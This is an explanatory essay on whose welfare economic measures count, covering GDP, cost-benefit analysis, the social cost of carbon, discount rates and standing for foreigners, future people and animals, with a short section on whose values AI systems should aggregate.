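# Whose welfare a measure counts, and how following it faithfully can cause harm

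## What a welfare measure is and where the choice of who counts enters

A welfare measure is a number or set of numbers that people choosing between actions use to judge how well a group of beings is doing. Gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of an economy, is the best-known example, though its inventors meant it for something else. Regulators add up the gains and losses of a new rule in money. Health services compare treatments by how much healthy life each one adds, and charities rank programmes by the good they do per dollar. All of these measures count some beings and leave out others, and that choice can determine whether a project goes ahead.

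Institutions use a welfare measure to score their options. Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, call the usual procedure standard policy analysis. Analysts forecast the possible outcomes of each option, put a value on each outcome, weight the values by their probability, and rank the options by the result. For example, a bus line with a certain gain of 4 scores 4, while a tram with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 1 scores 4.5 and ranks higher. Foundations and charities use the same method to decide what to fund. Budolfson and Spears add that governments often depart from the ranking because of politics or other values. A gap in a measure therefore does harm only to the extent that someone acts on the score.

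### Four common forms

GDP grew out of an estimate of national income that the US Senate ordered in 1932. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) traces the order to Senator Robert La Follette, who saw federal spending as a way out of the Great Depression and needed figures to decide where the money should go. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study and, in *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), defined national income as the market value of everything a country's people produce in a year, less the goods they use up in producing it. This figure fell from 83.0 billion dollars in 1929 to 39.4 billion in 1932, a drop of 53 percent before adjusting for falling prices and perhaps 30 to 40 percent after. Modern GDP differs in some details, such as covering production inside a country's borders and not deducting wear on machines and buildings.

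Kuznets expected readers to take the figure for more than it was. He left out unpaid work in the home and illegal trades such as bootlegging. In extracts that the research group PRIME reprints in *GDP*, he objects to inferring that a nation's welfare has fallen 30 percent because its income has, or that a country with twice the income is twice as well off. His best-known warning is that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Johnston (2026), in *Beyond GDP*, includes the sentence's last words, "as defined above", which other writers often leave out. They show that Kuznets was warning about one definition of income, which leaves open whether a broader one would do better.

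Despite the warning, people widely read GDP as a sign of well-being. *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter by the UN Statistics Division for the international accounting standard, acknowledges this and notes that the statisticians who compile GDP routinely advise against it. GDP had become a proxy, a simpler quantity that people pursue in place of what they really value. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, also calls GDP a proxy and proposes 31 indicators to complement it.

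Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. The legal scholar Matthew Adler describes the standard version in The Regulatory Review's *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012). The analyst adds up what each person who gains would pay for the gain, then subtracts what each person who loses would accept as compensation. Suppose a filter on a factory chimney costs 2 million dollars a year, and 100,000 people downwind would each pay 30 dollars a year for cleaner air. The benefits come to 3 million dollars, so the filter passes. If the same people were poorer and could spare only 15 dollars each, the benefits would come to 1.5 million and the filter would fail, though the smoke would damage their lungs just as much. Budolfson and Spears regard it as a serious fault in a plain sum of money values that harm to the poor counts for less simply because they can pay less to avoid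 it.

Health economists often measure benefits in units of health instead of money, usually the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a year of illness usually scores in between, depending on how people rate that state in surveys. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years at 0.6 yields 6 QALYs, and one that gives five years in full health yields 5. A health service with a fixed budget can then look for the treatments that yield the most QALYs for the money. The total includes the patient's health, but it includes the effect on a daughter who gives up her job to nurse him only if the analyst decides to add it.

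The most general form of welfare measure is the social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the welfare of all counted individuals. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, describes it as a rule for comparing lists of well-being numbers, one per person. The utilitarian rule adds the numbers up. A prioritarian rule first applies a curve that flattens as it rises to each number, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose two people's well-being would be 100 and 4 under one policy and 64 and 36 under another. The plain sums are 104 and 100, so a utilitarian picks the first policy. If the curve is the square root, the totals are 10 + 2 = 12 and 8 + 6 = 14, so a prioritarian picks the second.

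Budolfson and Spears give a version that policy analysts often use:

$$W=\sum_{i\in\text{humans}}\frac{c_i^{\,1-\theta}}{1-\theta}$$

Here $c_i$ is person *i*'s consumption, including health, leisure and anything else the person would pay for, and $\theta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. One more dollar for a person at level $c$ adds $c^{-\theta}$ to the total. When $\theta$ is 0, every dollar counts the same, so the formula just adds up money. When $\theta$ is 2, a dollar for someone who lives on 2,000 dollars a year adds a hundred times as much as a dollar for someone who lives on 20,000.

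### Who, what and how

Each of these measures depends on three choices: whom to include, how to measure their welfare, and how to add the results together. Economists have argued at length about the last two. Adler distinguishes three kinds of answer to the second: pleasant and unpleasant experience, the satisfaction of preferences, and a list of objective goods such as health or knowledge. Utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about the third. The choice of whom to include is easier to miss because it is only one word under the summation sign in the formula above. Someone could replace "humans" with "residents of Belgium" or "animals that can suffer" without changing the rest of the formula.

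The choice of how to measure welfare can also affect who counts. A hen has no money, and neither does a person who will be born in 2150. An analyst who measures welfare by willingness to pay therefore excludes both, even if they are on the official list of those who count, unless someone alive now pays on their behalf.

Economists call the first choice a question of standing. A being has standing in a welfare measure when its own gains and losses count there. The term comes from law, and Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, compares this requirement to the rule that a plaintiff needs standing before a court will hear the case. The traditional instruction to add up effects "to whomsoever they accrue" has in practice left open who counts, although it sounds as though it includes everybody. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit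 Analysis*, report that most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague guidance on whose costs and benefits to count.

A being without standing can still affect the total. A measure directly includes a being's welfare if it counts that welfare for its own sake, and indirectly includes it if it counts it only as far as someone with standing cares about it or benefits from it. Budolfson and Spears give the example of birds that die because of climate change. Standard policy analysis counts the deaths of billions of birds as a loss only to the extent that humans lose something, such as pest control or the pleasure of seeing birds. The loss may be large if people care a great deal, but it would fall to zero if they stopped caring about birds or benefiting from them, however the birds fared. An omitted party is a being whom a decision affects but whose welfare the measure does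 not directly include.

Leaving someone out of a welfare measure need not distort its ranking of options. The utilitarian and prioritarian rules share a property that Adler calls separability, which means that people who fare equally well under two options have no influence on which one ranks higher. An analyst who uses either rule to compare two bridge designs can therefore ignore everyone whose welfare would be the same under both. But leaving out people or animals whom the choice does affect can distort the ranking.

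### One project, four groups

A hypothetical project shows how much the choice of who counts can affect the result. The project would raise the welfare of a country's residents by 10 units, but lower that of foreigners by 6, people not yet born by 5, and farmed animals by 3. An analyst first counts only the residents, then adds the other groups one at a time.

| Group added | Effect on the group | Running total | Verdict |
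|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | +10 | +10 | Go ahead |
| Foreigners | −6 | +4 | Go ahead |
| Future people | −5 | −1 | Reject |
| Farmed animals | −3 | −4 | Reject |

Every row uses the same forecasts, unit and rule for adding up. Only the list of who counts changes, and the verdict reverses at the third step.

Residents can be counted with or without each of the other three groups, which gives eight combinations. The project fails in the two that include both foreigners and future people, and passes in the other six. The order of the rows is therefore a little misleading, because it makes future people look decisive on their own. Counting the animals never changes the verdict at these numbers, although their loss is as real as anyone's. An official could grant them standing, announce the reform, and still approve and reject exactly the same versions of the project as before.

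All of this assumes that a unit is the same amount of welfare whoever gains or loses it, and that assumption is a problem. Adler argues that a social welfare function cannot work without comparisons between individuals. Suppose we can use a theory of well-being to determine whether a person is better off in one outcome than in another, and by how much on that person's own scale, but not to compare one person's gain with another's. An analyst could then double every number on the foreigners' scale without contradicting the theory. Their loss would become 12, the running total at the second step would become −2, and the project would fail one row earlier. Both sets of numbers contain the same information, so the verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

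Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem by adding up dollars, but this produces results like the one for the factory's poorer neighbours. Comparing welfare between species is even harder. Budolfson and Spears say the lack of good methods for doing so is one reason policy analysis almost never includes animal welfare. Someone who does include animals has to choose a welfare weight, the factor by which one being's welfare is multiplied before it is added to the total. A weight of 2 would turn the animals' loss from 3 into 6, and the project would then fail if the measure counted animals and either foreigners or future people. How much a being's welfare affects the result therefore depends on its weight as well as on whether it has standing.

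Suppose a planning ministry must decide on this project, and its rules give standing only to residents. Its forecasts and arithmetic are correct, and no official has falsified the figures or has a private interest in the outcome. The measure comes to +10, so the ministry approves the project. This is faithful execution, which means raising a measure as written, without cheating, mistakes or a hidden aim. The omitted parties lose 14 units in total, and an auditor who checked the ministry's work against its rules would find nothing wrong.

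Whether the ministry has failed by its own standards depends on what the residents' total was for. If the ministry cares only about residents, the total measures exactly what it cares about, and anyone who objects is objecting to its values. If it means to serve everyone and uses the residents' total because that figure is easy to get, the total is a proxy, and in this case it is a bad one. Many proxies are good enough. Budolfson and Spears argue that policy analysis based on human preferences can be the best available tool even for someone who thinks welfare consists in something else, provided that its rankings stay close to the right ones in the case at hand. The ministry's rankings do not, and a formal model now describes the conditions under which continually increasing a proxy destroys the value it stood for.

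The ministry's decision raises two questions. The first is how the choice of who counts changes what institutions do, given that officials consider laws, budgets and voters as well as a score. The second is whether following a flawed measure exactly is a distinct danger, or an ordinary mistake about goals accompanied by correct calculations.

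## Deciding whose interests are counted

The planning ministry's rule gave standing only to residents, and someone had to make that choice. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. They named four groups whose standing is hard to settle, each for a different reason: foreigners, people living in a country illegally, fetuses and criminals. Foreigners have clear preferences and perhaps the money to back them, but they live in another country. People living in a country illegally are residents without permission to be there. A fetus has no preferences that anyone could ask about, and people disagree about whether it has interests at all. A burglar may be a citizen with a fixed address, but it is hard to decide whether what he wants should count.

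Whittington and MacRae also list four ways of giving a person or entity standing: letting it take part in the decision, counting its preferences if it has meaningful ones, counting its welfare if it cannot express preferences, or having somebody it did not choose represent it. This idea of standing is broader than being counted in the total, because taking part or being represented gives a being some influence over the process without guaranteeing that its interests are counted.

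How a being's interests enter a measure matters even when everyone agrees that the being counts. Suppose a town is thinking of closing a small, crumbling primary school and moving its pupils to a bigger one. A seven-year-old pupil has no vote at the town meeting. She wants to stay with her friends, so counting her preferences favors keeping the school open. If the analyst instead counts her welfare and expects her to learn to read faster at the bigger school, that favors closing it. A children's commissioner might argue either way.

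### Where, who and what

An analyst should decide who has standing, meaning whose interests count, before forecasting any effects. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a University of Queensland textbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, recommends this order because the analyst otherwise can't know which effects to forecast. An analyst who waits until the forecasts are in will also know how counting different people changes the result, and could choose whom to count to get a preferred verdict.

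Boardman and colleagues divide the decision into three steps: where, who and what. The analyst first draws a boundary, which may be national, subnational or larger than a nation. The analyst then chooses which people inside the boundary have standing, and finally which of their preferences to count, since some people want things that harm them, such as addictive drugs, and some would pay for outcomes that affect only other people.

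The first step can follow two different rules, counting everyone a policy affects or only people within the government's jurisdiction. The Queensland chapter gives the example of a new hospital in Moreton Bay that would take pressure off hospitals in nearby Brisbane. It concludes that people in Brisbane should have standing because they would benefit. Brisbane is in Queensland, so both rules would count them. But under the same chapter's guidance, the Queensland government need not count people in New South Wales, the neighbouring state, because they are outside its jurisdiction. The chapter acknowledges that this causes problems when a policy affects people across the border.

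In practice, analysts usually follow the second rule. Johansson and de Rus (2015) searched the literature and the most influential guidelines and found that the standard approach is to overlook foreigners' benefits, usually without explicit discussion. Analysts sometimes include these benefits only because they cannot separate them out. A railway's ticket sales, for example, do not show which passengers were tourists.

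Boardman and colleagues ask whether undocumented residents should have standing, which is a good test of the second step. For example, a county might be considering a free clinic that would cost $1 million a year. Residents with legal status would gain $0.8 million from it and undocumented residents $0.5 million. The clinic passes if both groups count, because the benefits total $1.3 million, but it fails if only residents with legal status count. The county boundary doesn't settle who counts, because both groups live inside it.

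*A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* suggests that national standing seems to rest on the idea that benefits should count only for those who pay for a project through their taxes. This idea would include undocumented residents, because they pay sales tax, but it would also leave out newborn babies, whom nobody wants to exclude. The paper describes the orthodox rule as giving standing to the whole of society, or at least to legal citizens. Whether the clinic's benefits count depends on which of those two versions is used.

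If the county excludes undocumented residents anyway, they can still affect the result at the third step, but only through legal residents' preferences about them. Some legal residents might together pay 0.3 million to see their neighbours treated, which would raise the benefits to 1.1 million, enough for the clinic to pass. Others might pay 0.2 million to keep those neighbours out, which would lower the total to 0.9 million, and the clinic would fail again. The analyst then has to decide whether to count preferences that come from kindness or hostility.

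The third step also covers criminals. Economists of crime have mostly counted an offender's gain like any other gain. Their critics object that this is a moral judgement, but excluding the gain is one too. The Queensland chapter excludes the gains from theft and illegal drugs, and advises students that the law will usually settle contentious cases. This is sensible advice for evaluating a bus route, but it fails when the policy under study would change the law. An analyst who ignores cannabis users' enjoyment because cannabis is illegal leaves out one of the main benefits of legalising it, even though the same rule would count that enjoyment once cannabis was legal.

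### What a tonne of carbon costs, and to whom

The social cost of carbon is a clear example of how much standing matters. It is an estimate in dollars of the long-term net damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, illness, flooded property and changed heating bills. US agencies began using such estimates after a court decision in 2008, and a working group of federal agencies produced a common set in 2010. That group counted damage anywhere in the world. In 2017 the first Trump administration disbanded the group and switched to counting damage within the United States.

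GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compares the two sets of estimates. Officials had also changed the discount rates, which determine how much analysts reduce the value of future damage when comparing it with costs today, but GAO compared both sets at a 3 percent rate and in 2018 dollars. Both sets came from the same economic models.

| Year of emission | Damage worldwide, per tonne | Damage in the United States, per tonne |
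|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

Suppose a rule would have prevented a million tonnes of emissions in 2020 at a cost of 20 million dollars. Its benefits are 50 million dollars if the whole world counts and 7 million if only the United States does, so they exceed the cost only when the whole world counts. For any measure that costs between 7 and 50 dollars per tonne, changing who counts is enough to reverse the verdict, without any further climate science or economics.

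News figures for the social cost of carbon give a less clean comparison. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports 42 dollars a tonne under Obama, less than 5 in Trump's first term and 190 under Biden. Only part of that change comes from whether harm to foreigners was counted, because officials had also updated the science and economics before setting the 190 figure.

The second Trump administration went further than the first. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), the official in charge of White House regulatory review told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. The memorandum, M-25-27 of 5 May 2025, limits them to domestic effects unless the law demands more. Under it, even an agency that has to estimate the quantity of emissions should not put a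 money value on the damage. If an agency must produce a dollar figure, it should follow the 2003 general guidance on regulatory analysis as far as the law allows.

Limiting the estimate to domestic effects lowers it from 50 dollars to about 7. Banning dollar values removes the remaining 7 as well, so the monetary total also omits an American whose house floods more often. Clark defends the ban by citing uncertainty about, among other things, the human contribution to climate change, future population and the right discount rate. He argues that officials would rely too much on shaky numbers when weighing them against solid ones. He has a point, since a precise-looking figure can mislead. But leaving an effect without a price amounts to estimating it at zero in the dollar total, and zero is hard to defend as the most likely value.

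The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon worked this way. Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the agency's analysis for repealing limits on power plant emissions put no money value on the climate damage from the repeal. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* describes as the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. It also scrapped its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and EPA (2026) put the savings to American taxpayers at more than 1.3 trillion dollars. It repealed the power plant limits in September, according to a Politico story relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's EPA Rollback May Complicate Its Own Supreme Court Climate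 Strategy*. As of December 2026 the memorandum appears to be still in force, but it applies to fewer climate rules.

### Should a government count foreigners?

People who favour narrow standing usually argue from a government's mandate or from who pays. An essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, sets out both arguments. The first is that voters elect representatives to look after them, and a government that gave everyone worldwide equal weight in defence or immigration policy might quickly exhaust its resources. The second is that Americans bear most of the costs of American climate rules, while by one estimate only 7 to 23 percent of the benefits stay in the country.

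I think of these as decent arguments about spending that get weaker when the subject is damage.

A government has no duty to build hospitals for its neighbours, but few people would conclude that it may poison their river because they cannot vote in its elections. Taxpayers fund the government's policies, but a farmer abroad also loses income if one of those policies makes his crops fail.

The mandate argument also does not require a weight of zero. If Americans count fully and foreigners count at some fraction $w$, a tonne emitted in 2020 costs

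$$7+43w$$

dollars, because 43 of the 50 dollars of damage happen abroad. The rule that costs 20 dollars a tonne passes as soon as $w$ exceeds about 0.30. Someone could think that a government should care three times as much about its own citizens as about anybody else and still approve the rule.

The case for wide standing starts from the fact that carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Ohio does the same damage as a tonne from Poland. If each country counts only the damage to itself, each will emit more than if it counted the damage to everyone, and all will suffer from the others' emissions. *Comments on the Consideration of the Interagency Working Group's Social Cost* (2023) argues that the United States should therefore use the global figure to encourage other countries to do the same. It adds that damage abroad also affects the United States at home and harms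 American interests overseas. The Institute for Policy Integrity submitted the comments to the EPA with nine other organisations, most of them environmental groups.

This argument for the global number does not give foreigners standing. It counts their losses only because doing so is supposed to benefit Americans. The submission quotes a condition from the economist Matthew Kotchen under which using the full global cost is in a country's own interest: its cuts must lead others to cut in proportion to the ratio of external to internal damage. On GAO's figures that ratio is 43 to 7, or about 6.1. Each tonne the United States cuts would therefore have to lead to about 6.1 tonnes of cuts elsewhere. Americans would then gain 7 dollars on each of 7.1 tonnes, or about 50 dollars, which equals the full global cost of one tonne. If other countries only matched the cut tonne for tonne, the gain would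 be 14 dollars. The Institute for Policy Integrity says that reciprocity alone justifies the full global value. That claim depends on a large response from other countries, and anyone who doubts that they respond so strongly needs the moral argument as well.

The submission also relies on the law. A federal environmental statute tells agencies to recognise the "worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems", and in 2020 a federal court in California struck down the repeal of a rule on wasted gas partly because the agency had dropped the global estimates. The court found that no regulatory rule or order required officials to exclude effects abroad. Clark replied in 2025 that his office knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to quantify emissions or price the damage. Both statements can be true, which leaves the choice to whoever holds office.

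Supporters of wide standing may not like that it can make a rule look worse. American regulators value a prevented death at about 11 million dollars, based on what Americans on average would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The Mercatus Center essay points out that a worldwide average would be roughly 2 million, because most of the world is poorer, and argues that an analyst who counts the world's climate losses must also use the world's value for deaths. If only Americans count, a rule that prevents ten American deaths and a million tonnes of emissions is worth 117 million dollars, with 110 million from the prevented deaths and 7 million from the prevented emissions. If everyone counts, the same rule is worth 70 million, with 20 million from the deaths and 50 million from the emissions.

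The result comes from the averaging. An analyst who instead added up what the people at risk would themselves pay could keep 11 million for each of the ten Americans, and the rule would be worth 160 million. But that analyst would also value a death in Malawi far below one in Ohio, which is the problem of the factory's poorer neighbours on a larger scale.

For a while, US guidance let officials avoid choosing a single answer to whose interests count. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes 2023 guidance that allowed agencies to count some effects on noncitizens abroad, but recommended a separate analysis for US citizens and residents where agencies could reasonably separate the two. An official who sees both totals at least knows that the result depends on whose interests are counted.

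### Who decides who decides

Someone still has to choose between the totals. Whittington and MacRae suggest changing which experts take part, or having the experts decide with politicians, and they concede that some disputes will remain unresolved. The Queensland chapter says that political and moral debates should not influence the choice, but also that standing is about capturing those who "should" count. It is hard to see how an analyst could decide who should count without taking a side in those debates. The Mercatus Center essay is more straightforward, treating the choice as one of values and predicting that the answer will change when a different party wins.

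A vote can settle whose interests are counted only after someone has decided who may vote. Imagine a town where 100 people can vote and 80 cannot. The 100 vote on whether to admit the 80 as voters, and refuse by 55 to 45. If the 80 had also voted, all in favour, the motion would have passed by 125 to 55. Each electorate has a majority for its own membership, so majority rule cannot determine which result is right.

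Some electorates are still better than others, and an electorate can grow. In many countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. But those women could argue, march and put pressure on their relatives, which animals and people not yet born cannot do.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers of AI systems face the same problem. Some of them hope to avoid imposing their own morals by building a system that learns society's views and acts on the combined result. Baum objects that society has no single combined view to learn. Designers must first decide whose views to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. They cannot leave these choices to the system, because it would need the answers before it could consult anybody. Baum calls the political version of this problem the issue of "who gets to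 vote on who gets to vote".

Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They might like to go fast, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed, which would add up to an enormous amount of energy across a worldwide fleet. A designer who lets the car learn only from its passengers excludes everyone else's interests, even without deciding to.

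Baum uses "standing" slightly differently, to mean that the system takes account of a being's values rather than its gains and losses. A robot on a pig farm that learned only from humans could still treat pigs well if those humans cared about them. This would again be indirect inclusion, and the pigs' treatment would depend on which humans the robot learned from. Baum worries that a robot trained on the views of farm managers might be harsher than the farmhands it replaced.

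People can also exploit the choice of whom to include. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers could give standing only to their allies. He also describes a much worse possibility, in which a powerful system follows the combined values of everyone currently alive and a group changes the system's behaviour by killing those who disagree. The system would still be following its rule correctly. A designer could forbid this, but the prohibition would have to come from outside the combined values, because the killing changes what those values are.

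None of this shows that designers should build in their own moral theory instead. Baum acknowledges that a system built to maximise welfare raises the same question of whose welfare to include. A designer can also let the initial group add members later, as voters have done. That makes the first choice less final, though the 55 people in the town who voted no would still make the decision.

It is uncertain whether some beings, such as fish, crayfish and perhaps AI systems, have any welfare to count. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) propose that a system merits moral consideration if, on the available evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. This is a low bar, and it leaves open how much such a system should count. One method is to weight each system by the probability that it has welfare, so that a system with a 1 percent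 chance counts for a hundredth of a being that certainly has it. But software is easy to copy. A million copies would count for as much as 10,000 people, and a company could outweigh a small town by renting more computers to run them. Baum argues that giving AI systems standing could let them outweigh everyone else, but that refusing it only because they are numerous would resemble a minority disenfranchising a majority. Bradley and Saad consider avoiding the problem by not creating such systems, but think this may be unrealistic.

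## Counting people who do not yet exist

The people who will be alive in 2126 cannot vote, march or pay for anything now, so they depend on analysts to count their gains and losses. Viscusi and Schoonover (2024), in *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, want American agencies to count such effects however far in the future they occur, but concede that very distant ones may barely change the total. Both can be true because analysts discount future gains and losses, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year before they arrive.

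That percentage is the discount rate. If a loss of size $F$ arrives in $t$ years and the discount rate is $r$, its present value is

$$PV=\frac{F}{(1+r)^t}$$

Suppose an old landfill will leak in 100 years and do a million dollars of harm to the people who live nearby by then.

| Discount rate | The analyst divides the harm by | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.2 | $138,000 |
| 3% | 19.2 | $52,000 |
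| 7% | 868 | $1,150 |

A town that could seal the landfill today for $100,000 would do so at a discount rate of 2 percent but not at 3 percent. At 7 percent, sealing it would not be worth $1,200. All three calculations count the people of 2126, and nobody disputes the size of their loss.

Over longer periods, discounting shrinks even enormous losses to very little. At 2 percent, a trillion dollars of harm in 1,000 years has a present value of about $2,500. Viscusi and Schoonover describe a 2004 case in which a federal appeals court found the EPA's radiation standards for a nuclear waste site deficient because they covered only the first 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended a million. At any of the rates in the table, harm in the year 10,001 would have a present value of practically zero, so the court required the agency to protect people who would have had almost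 no weight in a cost-benefit analysis.

### Richer people and later people

Economists usually explain the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

$$r=\delta+\theta g$$

Here $\delta$ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less just because it comes later, and $g$ is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. As before, $\theta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, so one more dollar at consumption level $c$ adds $c^{-\theta}$ to total welfare.

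If consumption grows at rate $g$, a dollar that arrives in $t$ years goes to someone whose consumption is $c(1+g)^t$, so it adds only $(1+g)^{-\theta t}$ times as much welfare as a dollar today. For small rates, the welfare added falls by roughly $\theta g$ a year. An analyst who also reduces the weight of welfare by $\delta$ a year adds the two rates. The British government's 3.5 percent discount rate, for example, combines a time preference of 1.5 percent with a $\theta$ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026).

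The growth term $\theta g$ reflects differences in wealth and has little to do with time. A dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, whether they are neighbours today or live a century apart. If growth stopped, the term would fall to zero. If people in 2126 were poorer than people today, it would turn negative, and a dollar for them would count for more.

Pure time preference discounts the welfare of future people however rich or poor they are. At 1.5 percent a year, a broken leg in 2126 counts for 23 percent as much as an equally painful one today, and at 0.1 percent it counts for 90 percent. An analyst who chooses 1.5 percent therefore gives people a century from now a welfare weight of 0.23, though the choice looks technical.

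Future people can also count for more if they are richer, because richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of dying. American regulators value a prevented death at $11 million. If that value grew by 2 percent a year along with incomes, it would reach about $80 million in a century, which is $4.1 million in present value at a 3 percent discount rate. Without that growth, the present value would be only $570,000. If the value grew faster than the discount rate, a death in 2126 would count for more than a death today. The economist Kip Viscusi sees no valid economic reason for favouring future generations in this way. Kysar (2007) answers in *Discounting . . . on Stilts* that the result follows from the method, because a plain sum of what people would pay always gives more weight to the lives of the rich.

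### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the British government that the world should cut emissions deeply and soon. He preferred a discount rate of 1.4 percent, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. This rate is the sum of a time preference of 0.1 percent and growth of 1.3 percent multiplied by a $\theta$ of 1.

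William Nordhaus, who built the climate-economy model DICE, objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's case for immediate drastic cuts depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate and would not survive assumptions consistent with actual market interest and savings rates. His 2013 version of DICE used a time preference of 1.5 percent and a $\theta$ of 1.45, according to *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017).

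Putting Nordhaus's numbers into Stern's formula one at a time shows that most of the difference between their results comes from time preference. At Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, a million dollars of harm in 100 years has a present value of 249,000 dollars. Using Nordhaus's time preference alone raises the rate to 2.8 percent and lowers the present value to 63,000 dollars. Using his $\theta$ as well raises the rate to about 3.4 percent and lowers the present value to 36,000 dollars.

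Stern thought that a person's date of birth was no reason to count their welfare for less. He discounted future welfare by 0.1 percent a year only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which at that rate comes to about 10 percent over a century. Kysar objects even to this allowance when a policy could change the chance of survival. A government that neglected a danger of extinction would raise the discount rate, and the higher rate would then make the harm from that neglect look smaller.

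Nordhaus appealed to market rates, which people defend in two ways. One defence is that people are impatient, preferring a dollar now to a dollar next year, and that a government should respect this preference. But the preference is about their own lives. Kysar asks why one generation's impatience should decide how much is left for another, and points out that discounting begins today, long before the people of 2126 begin waiting for any benefit.

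The other defence, which Kysar finds more plausible, is that the money could be invested for future generations instead. Suppose a project costs $10,000 today and prevents $1 million of harm in 100 years. If the same $10,000 went into a fund earning 7 percent a year, it would grow to $8.7 million by then. The people of 2126 could pay for the damage and have $7.7 million left, so they would be better off without the project, provided that someone sets up the fund and three or four generations leave it alone. If a government rejects the project and spends the $10,000 on current consumption, they get no compensation. Kysar mainly objects that analysts assume this compensation will happen and leave it to politicians, or count on economic growth to provide it.

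Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defend time preference on ethical grounds. They fault Stern for ignoring a tradition, going back to David Hume, in which people may care more about those close to them, and they expect most of the public to agree. Their argument resembles the case for giving foreigners a fraction of a citizen's weight. It supports counting grandchildren more than distant descendants, but it fits poorly with a constant yearly discount rate. At 1.5 percent, someone alive in 2226 gets less than a quarter of the weight of someone alive in 2126, although both are strangers to almost everyone alive today.

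Stern returned to the dispute in *Ethics, equity and the economics of climate change* (2015), arguing that market interest rates are little help in choosing a discount rate for climate policy. Those rates reflect ordinary investments in an economy that people expect to keep growing. Unchecked warming could reduce that growth, so the right discount rate depends partly on the climate policy the analyst is using it to judge.

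Someone can reject time preference without accepting Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent. If they keep Stern's 0.1 percent but expect growth of 2 percent and set $\theta$ at 2, their discount rate is 4.1 percent, which is higher than the rate from Nordhaus's numbers. They give future people nearly full weight but still value the million dollars of harm at only 18,000, because they expect the victims to be seven times as rich.

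### What American agencies use

Cordes writes that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, first told agencies to use a discount rate of 10 percent after inflation and lowered it to 7 percent in 1992. In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, OMB asked agencies for results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate represents how people trade present consumption against future consumption, and the 7 percent rate represents the return on private capital that a regulation might displace.

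OMB proposed a single discount rate of 1.7 percent in April 2023 and settled on 2.0 percent that November (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB also replaced the 7 percent calculation with a method that converts displaced investment into lost consumption, then discounts all consumption at the same rate. The journal article *Circular A-4* (2025) estimates that lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent can more than double the social cost of carbon.

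Experts disagreed about the lower rate. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reports wide support for 2 percent among economists and philosophers. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the experts OMB asked to review the draft, says that most of the reviewers thought the change ill-advised. Cordes, another reviewer, thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise and warned that it came from years when central banks had deliberately held interest rates down. He preferred 3 percent, with 2 percent as a low alternative and 4 or 5 percent as a high one.

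An executive order in January 2025 required OMB to revoke the 2023 guidance, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but said they do not apply to regulatory analysis. As of December 2026, agencies therefore appear to be back at 3 and 7 percent for regulations. The 2003 guidance also lets them add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm in 100 years had benefits of $138 million under the 2023 guidance. Its benefits are now $52 million at 3 percent and just over $1 million at 7 percent, both less than its cost. For greenhouse gases, the rate often no longer matters because agencies have instructions to avoid putting a money value on the damage.

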